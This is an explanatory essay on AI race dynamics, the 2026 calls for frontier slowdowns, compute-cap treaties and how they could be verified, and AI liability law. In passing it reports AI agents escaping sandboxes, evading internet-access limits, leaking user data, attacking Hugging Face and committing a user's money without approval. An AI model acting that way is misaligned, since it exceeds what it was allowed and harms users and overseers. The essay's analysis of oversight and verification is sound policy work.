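Other assumptions change the threshold. Someone who expects a disaster to kill everyone would rate its harm far above the value of winning. If that harm is set at 900, racing against a pacing rival is worthwhile only if *p* is below 5%. Hostility raises the threshold. If a developer thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, pacing together has no value to it, and racing against a pacing rival is worthwhile up to a *p* of 50%. Many American officials think about China in roughly this way.

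The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful. If each racer independently has a 40% chance of causing disaster, the chance with two racers is 64%. A developer whose rival is racing then expects −46 from racing and −40 from pacing, so it should pace. In this version of the game, the same is true whenever each racer's own risk is above a third. The argument that a developer must race because its rivals are racing is therefore good only if the developer thinks its own entry adds little to the danger.

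### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among any number of teams, each of which chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

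Armstrong and colleagues first modeled teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams balance these effects by choosing a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and µ is the range over which capability varies. When µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting safety gains little. With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose a safety level of 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

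They were surprised to find that the risk of disaster can rise when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.8. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.4, which gives it slightly less than a 40% chance of a result worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of a result worth 0.5, which is slightly better on average, so it doesn't try to win. When the lead is small, the leader has to be much less careful to deter the runner-up from trying. With two teams, and µ and enmity at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's capability.

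This complicates the case for AI companies being more open with each other. OpenAI recently published an internal measure of its progress, and Pachocki acknowledged in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Armstrong and colleagues allow for such a reply, noting that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

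Their formula also complicates the case for denying chips to China. Export controls increase the American lead, which leaves more room for caution, but they may also increase enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 but doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

This model and the two-developer game both describe a single race in which the first to finish takes the prize. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and none has won for good. A company that can catch up later loses less by waiting a month than either model implies. The pressure to keep going would grow if companies believed the next lead would be permanent, as some may now that AI helps build its successors.

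### The call of September 2026

Frontier developers were already discussing a slowdown before Amodei's essay. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had suggested that the world would benefit from having the option of a coordinated and verified pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week with a public warning about AI.

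Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. AI's faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had changed his mind. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time.

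His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

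The evaluators could provide some of the trust that the two-developer game requires, since a company that can see its rival holding back has less reason to race. Amodei committed Anthropic only to this step, which it could take alone.

Altman and Musk backed Amodei the same day, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, he thought the essay pointed in the right direction but left details to work out, and he connected it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms that would make this "more than just talk". But The Indian Express reports that he also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and let open-source models thrive alongside closed ones.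 Someone who wants to limit capability could accept thriving open-source models only if they stayed under the limit too.

The executives disagreed about whether they could act together without the government. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements usually harm customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the companies that working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny, and Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the pause Anthropic had suggested. Amodei asked for waivers. Altman answered on 13 September that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Altman is right that each company can publish its own limits and invite the others to match them. A cautious company would most like an explicit bargain, in which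 it stops on condition that another does, but that carries more legal risk.

The governments were less receptive. Trump's refusal to slow down makes sense in the two-developer game if *p* is near zero, and he does dismiss fears of an AI takeover. China's Global Times objected to the motive, which it took to be holding China back. That objection would apply even if *p* were high, because a Chinese reader who accepted all the claims about rogue agents could still suspect that America would use a pause to extend its lead, especially as Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips.

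There was still some cooperation. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the move. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but it would give each government slightly better information about the danger.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated on 30 November that a complete pause on AI is infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. Zvi replied that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. This is a fair request, because if Amodei would still refuse, his disagreement with people who want a moratorium does not depend on China, and no treaty would change his mind.

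### What slowed and what did not

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei asked anyone to. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, then released the model to a limited group of users. By mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

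In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman described a further pause at OpenAI, which stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They gave no figure. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed a series of security failures. In one of them, an agent got round limits on its internet access, reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images. Webtekno also said it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

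The evidence that OpenAI abandoned a release is weaker. At the end of September, Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) relayed a report that the company had dropped its newest model because its researchers raised safety concerns. The newsletter doesn't name the model, and calls the release "scrapped" in one place and stopped "at least for now" in another. If OpenAI did hold a model back, the gap in its releases was short, because it brought out GPT-6.2 in November, about two months after GPT-6.

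According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one model. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the pre-training delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

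Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. He says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. But competition is the most likely reason he set his own company's wait at less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends.

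OpenAI's measurements show continued acceleration. The company tracks its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, so lower scores are better. On its main test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's next internal model scores better still. Zvi also mentions that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and nobody outside the company can check scores on its private code.

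Even if the curve is accurate, it is better evidence about 2026 as a whole than about the months since September. Pachocki attributes most of this year's gains to long-term research and investment in computing, so a cut made in the autumn might not show up until 2027. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, and has proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they can monitor their models better. Developers have not yet agreed on a limit. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

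Investment and demand have not slowed either. Anthropic made its record-breaking stock market debut in November. In September, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A cut in orders for chips and data centres would be stronger evidence of a slowdown than a late release, because it would limit what the companies could train next year. None of the delays OpenAI and Anthropic announced involved such a cut.

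Publicly available models are also a poor guide to what companies have built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use only.

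That option would slow releases but not the race. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Mills's sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters about their fears may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the companies did not dispute in their replies that the stronger models exist, and some of those models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the models to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

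Anthropic and OpenAI have each accepted delays of weeks, and Anthropic has promised a short wait between model generations, so competition leaves them some choice. But nobody has shown that frontier AI as a whole is advancing more slowly than it was in the summer.

### Whose interest a slowdown serves

Amodei's critics attributed his call for a slowdown to commercial interest. Karpf noted that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position would like the race to stop where it is. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making the case for ending open source and concentrating economic power in Anthropic. Musk may also have had a financial motive for his support, because Anthropic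 is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

The charge fits only some of the facts. A common limit would protect the leader from being overtaken, and safety rules usually cost a small company more, in proportion to its size, than a large one. But the charge doesn't explain why OpenAI, which the critics regarded as the loser of that race, was considering a joint pause before Amodei published anything. It explains even less why, in July, more than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow down, though many of them stood to gain from their companies' growth. A leader also protects its position only if the others slow down too, and Anthropic's six weeks gave its rivals time to catch up.

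Some of the sacrifices were smaller than they sounded. Altman told Fortune that a stock market listing this year would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns. But IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff to expect one in 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, so it could have used any chips freed by a pause in training to serve paying customers.

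Amodei argues that commercial motives can favour safety. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

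Zvi objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. It is plausible that rivals would copy a safety practice to attract recruits if it requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is much less plausible that a rival would give up six months of progress to win over a few job candidates.

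The two-developer game shows why developers' motives can't be judged from the speeches. At a 40% risk, a developer that sincerely wants to pace would like its rival to pace. So would a developer that secretly intends to race, because it gets 20 if its rival holds back and −10 if its rival races. Both would therefore publish the same essay, and outsiders can tell them apart only if one does something that a secret racer would be unwilling to do.

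### A pause that costs something

The most convincing evidence that companies would hold back would be a company that paused for a long time while a rival overtook it. The company would have to say beforehand what it was waiting for, and outsiders would have to confirm that it had stopped. It would also have to lose customers or staff to the rival and still wait until it had met its own condition.

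OpenAI's charter has for years included a promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned that self-improving AI may be close, and each has in some form praised the other's recent safety commitments, yet they compete as hard as ever. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so it can keep the promise without ever acting on it. In OpenAI's November essay, Altman and Brockman went further in one respect, writing that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, but they proposed no way to enforce the limits they described.

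Anthropic may face a test in January. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Suppose by then OpenAI or Google has released a clearly better model, and Anthropic's outside evaluators report that serious problems remain. If Anthropic waited until spring to fix them and its share price fell, the cynical reading of Amodei's essay would be hard to maintain. If it began training on schedule with the problems unsolved, Amodei's critics would have good evidence that the company holds back only when doing so does little harm to its business. If the problems are solved by January, or no rival has moved ahead, the episode will provide little evidence either way.

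Governments would pass an equivalent test if the United States held back its own companies while Chinese developers caught up, or if China gave up a chance to take the lead. Trump's answer in September makes American restraint unlikely for now. The hotline offers a smaller and perhaps earlier test. If a Chinese or American laboratory loses control of a model and its government tells the other government before anyone else finds out, it will be accepting some embarrassment to make itself easier to trust.

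## Whether a limit on AI development could be enforced

If the American and Chinese governments both decided to limit AI development, each would still want proof that the other was doing so. Ideally they would limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Most proposals limit computing power instead, because inspectors can count chips, and chips can't be copied the way software can.

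### Why proposals target chips

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips for this, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies make the high-speed memory. Governments that monitored these firms could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. China has its own growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

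Large data centres are hard to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, draws about 10 megawatts day and night. It also needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place because the building is so small.

### Two proposed limits

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay on tool AI includes a plan for capping computing power, and MIRI's 2025 draft treaty includes a much stricter one.

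| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | Counts towards the same total | 10²³ FLOP |
| Oversight of training from | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Limit on running AI | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed speed, but inspectors check what chips are doing |
| Oversight of chip clusters from | About 1,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s |

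Aguirre wants to limit how fast AI runs as well as how much computation is used to train it, because people can't supervise a system that works far faster than they do. His speed limit equals about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. No model had reached his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so the cap may already be low enough to stop the next frontier models.

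He would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Phones already have security hardware that can lock a stolen handset, and he wants similar hardware in large clusters, so that they need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. The governor could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. The United States would impose the rules first, then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an international agency.

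Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a limit so low that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. They chose this limit to leave a margin for better training methods. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into sites it had declared. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training.

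A country that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Penalties would start with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy data centres by force, even in countries that had never joined.

The inspection clause has a serious flaw because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. The two countries are the first members of the council that must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still gather evidence with spies and satellites. But the accusing country might then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a data centre on incomplete evidence.

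### What inspectors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the test included only four of those.

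Sales records help identify who owns AI chips, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced. Most of those may belong to ordinary buyers who never announced their purchases, but nobody can rule out a large hidden cluster.

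A lower limit is harder to enforce because a smaller site can break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit. At the same speed per chip, a site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to pick out, would get there in 12 days. The same site would need 32 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching that limit within four months would take more than 95,000 H100s, and a site that size is difficult to conceal. Inspectors could probably enforce Aguirre's limit today but would struggle to enforce the treaty's, although a single breach of the treaty's limit would also be less dangerous with present methods.

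Chips that inspectors know about are easier to police. Inspectors could watch them with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and rerun samples of the work the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, as evidence of what its chips did. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the power cut. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

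The treaty assumes that inspectors mostly need to tell training apart from running a finished model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running. That assumption is out of date, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. A treaty signed today would also have to stop companies from using permitted models for forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues admit they don't know how hard that would be to check.

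### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would need 10²⁷ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in three years.

That estimate may be too low. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

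| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a 10²⁷ FLOP model would need after three years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Ho's best guess is that three years from now, a developer could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁷ FLOP model without exceeding the treaty's limit. A year later, 16 H100s could do it in about ten weeks, and the treaty does not cover monitoring of clusters that small. If governments kept Aguirre's cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could legally build models that would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods. To stop the permitted level of capability from rising, governments would have to cut the cap tenfold every year, and each cut would bring smaller data centres under inspection.

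Ho himself calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and some of the apparent gains may come from models that do well on tests but less well elsewhere. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher figure partly by assigning subjective weights to different levels of ability.

Better methods also seem to save less compute in small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run, ten years of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. If small runs benefit this much less, a hidden cluster would catch up more slowly than the table implies.

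A cap might itself slow these gains. Ho thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, some of which larger models produce. DistilBERT, an early language model, was trained on the output of a bigger model and kept 97% of its abilities while using 3% of the computing. If nobody may train a bigger model, developers lose a source of such data. But they could still use the output of existing models, and AI systems doing research may find better methods faster than people did. A cap without limits on research would probably cause a delay of years rather than decades.

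### What export controls have achieved

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips, but its aim is to hold back China, and American companies face no equivalent limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting time on the best chips in other countries, which appeared to be lawful although buying them was not. Data centres were quickly built in Southeast Asia to meet the demand.

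A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 days but would need more than 40 years to reach 10²⁷. The rule therefore targets frontier training and still allows smaller projects.

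Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre can't or won't identify those owners. A treaty limiting AI development would need similar checks, so the rule provides useful practice for enforcing it.

The rule is too new to judge, and it may not survive in court. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), points out that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also backed a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it doubted that its existing authority was enough.

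The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. These measures show that officials take smuggling seriously, but not how many chips reach China.

The controls have not put Chinese developers far behind. They make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and these trail the best closed models by some months. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

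Ho's estimate helps explain why the gap is so short. If the compute needed falls tenfold in a year, it falls about threefold in six months. A company with equally good methods would be only six months behind the leader with a third of its computing power, and about a year behind with a tenth. Export controls can therefore delay a rival, but they would have to cut its computing power drastically to delay it for long.

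A treaty also could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit on further training, which is meant only to keep people from improving these models much.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Aguirre expects his plan to need little surveillance. It would bind a handful of large companies, and chips could report how much computing they had done without revealing data or models. This is plausible as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data centre.

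The draft treaty is much more intrusive. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Inspectors would see all the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues think a government could track many of the top researchers, since the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But if efficiency kept improving, even home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

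Enforcement would also give great power to whoever runs it. A government that can switch off chips remotely can threaten every business that relies on them. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors, so that none of them controls the chips alone. The draft treaty gives the United States and China control over everyone else's AI development, so an Indian university, for example, would need approval from both to train a medium-sized model.

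Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it, which would be far worse for freedom. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. If superintelligence is distant, or if a secret project would build it anyway, people would live under surveillance for decades and get little protection.

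### A trial that would show verification works

Engineers have begun to test the tools on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that reruns declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in their success. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a tougher test, in which an independent team will try to defeat the monitoring and publish the results even if they are bad. The first version uses two servers with eight H100s each, and the resulting 16-chip cluster is the largest that the draft treaty would exempt.

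These trials don't involve both of the governments that would have to trust the results. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that hardly anyone in mainland China works on verifying AI treaties. The two countries could raise the subject in the official dialogue on AI that they agreed in May 2026 to start.

A convincing trial would put Chinese inspectors in a working American data centre and American inspectors in a Chinese one, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear test on its soil in 1988. At each site, a separate team would secretly mix forbidden training runs with permitted work, and the inspectors would have to spot them without seeing the models or any customer's data. If they caught all 30 of 30 forbidden runs, they would probably miss fewer than one in ten in future. Both governments would also have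 to publish the false alarms, because honest operators who were often accused would soon stop cooperating.

That would test only the monitoring of known chips. To test the search for hidden ones, each government could set up a few clusters of different sizes and challenge the other to find them. On present evidence, the searchers would probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s but miss many clusters of 1,000. That result would be evidence that a high cap is enforceable for now and that a low one is not.

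The two countries could start with a smaller agreement to exchange lists of their largest data centres and each accept one short-notice inspection at a site the other chooses. The inspection would be most informative at a site that does military work, because each government has most reason to suspect the other of cheating there.

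## Making developers pay for harm: how liability rules work

Courts can already make a developer pay for harm that its AI has done. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that this should be the main way of governing AI. He points out that a developer keeps the profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists often recommend taxing such risks, as with carbon dioxide, but a tax on AI would be hard to set because nobody can measure how much risk one training run adds. Once harm happens, however, people can often trace it to a particular system and its maker. A developer that expects to pay for harm will look for cheap ways to prevent it, without a regulator having to identify them first.

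Weil adds in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that liability works even though people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that question before writing a rule, but under liability a developer whose models do little harm pays little. Liability also gives a company a reason to keep looking for new precautions, because it pays for every accident, whereas a company that only has to satisfy a rule has no reason to do more. Weil thinks liability matters most for people who have no dealings with the company. Dissatisfied customers can put pressure on it by switching to a rival, but a non-customer whose bank account its AI agent has emptied cannot.

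### What a claimant has to prove

Tort law governs compensation for wrongs that don't depend on a contract. It varies by US state, but a person harmed by AI has three main ways to seek compensation.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury | Showing which precaution would have prevented the harm |
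| Product liability | The model is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the injury | Courts have often treated software as a service |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the kind of harm that makes it so | Courts rarely add activities to the list |

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that negligence law already applies to AI developers. Suppose researchers prompt an unreleased model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable even though it never sold the model. To decide whether the company took reasonable care, a court would consider expert opinion, any relevant safety law and what other companies do. A developer that skips a test all its rivals run will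 have trouble defending itself.

The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer cut a week from its safety testing and its model later gave someone dangerous medical advice, the injured user would have to show that another week of testing would have exposed the fault and led the company to fix it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to establish who is liable. Courts sometimes ease this burden. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning.

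AI agents make both fault and cause harder to prove. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Neither he nor the developer could have predicted those steps. A court might ask only whether a failure of that general kind was foreseeable, but Yao thinks the court would still be unsure how to divide the blame. The loss was also purely financial, and negligence law mostly covers physical injury and damage to property.

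Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts examine too few of the defendant's decisions. If a man runs someone over in an SUV, the court asks whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether they used the standard safety methods, which may not be good enough, but not whether they should have built the model at all.

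Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School disagrees with Weil about this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a jury could judge the release of an AI model in the same way. Ramakrishnan looked for an AI developer that had argued in court that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, but found none. The developers had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

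Product liability focuses on defects in the model rather than the developer's conduct. A product can be defective because of how the company made it, how it designed it, or what it failed to warn about. Dean Ball observes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that an influential 1998 restatement of American law brought the rule on design defects closer to negligence. A claimant now often has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability would cover a stolen model or one that a company uses only internally, because the company hasn't sold either.

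The third route doesn't require fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers, who must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous when people take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that judges hesitate to extend this rule and usually don't apply it to companies that have sold a dangerous object. A legislature could extend it by statute.

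A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, Senate Bill 358, takes a narrower approach. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities with fake emails and hides what it did. The developer would have to pay if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. Because some torts depend on intent, the court would presume that the AI had the same intent the court would infer if a person had behaved similarly.

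### A $10 million precaution

The negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million. Because that $50 million reduction is more than the precaution costs, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under Hand's test.

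Now suppose the developer would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than $1 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $10 million (1% of $1 billion) without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution costs $10 million and saves the developer only $5 million, so the developer leaves it out. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages. The threat of damages therefore doesn't fully deter it.

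A negligence rule can work better here because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole $10 million it would otherwise expect to pay.

| The most the firm can pay | Precaution saves the firm, under strict liability | Precaution saves the firm, under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $1.5 billion | $7.5 million | $15 million |
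| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

A firm that can pay $1.5 billion therefore takes the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. A firm that can pay only $1 billion breaks even on the precaution under negligence, and with slightly less money it would do better to skip it. The negligence column assumes that courts judge care perfectly and make a careless firm pay for every accident, including those the precaution would not have prevented, so real courts would give the firm a weaker incentive to take care.

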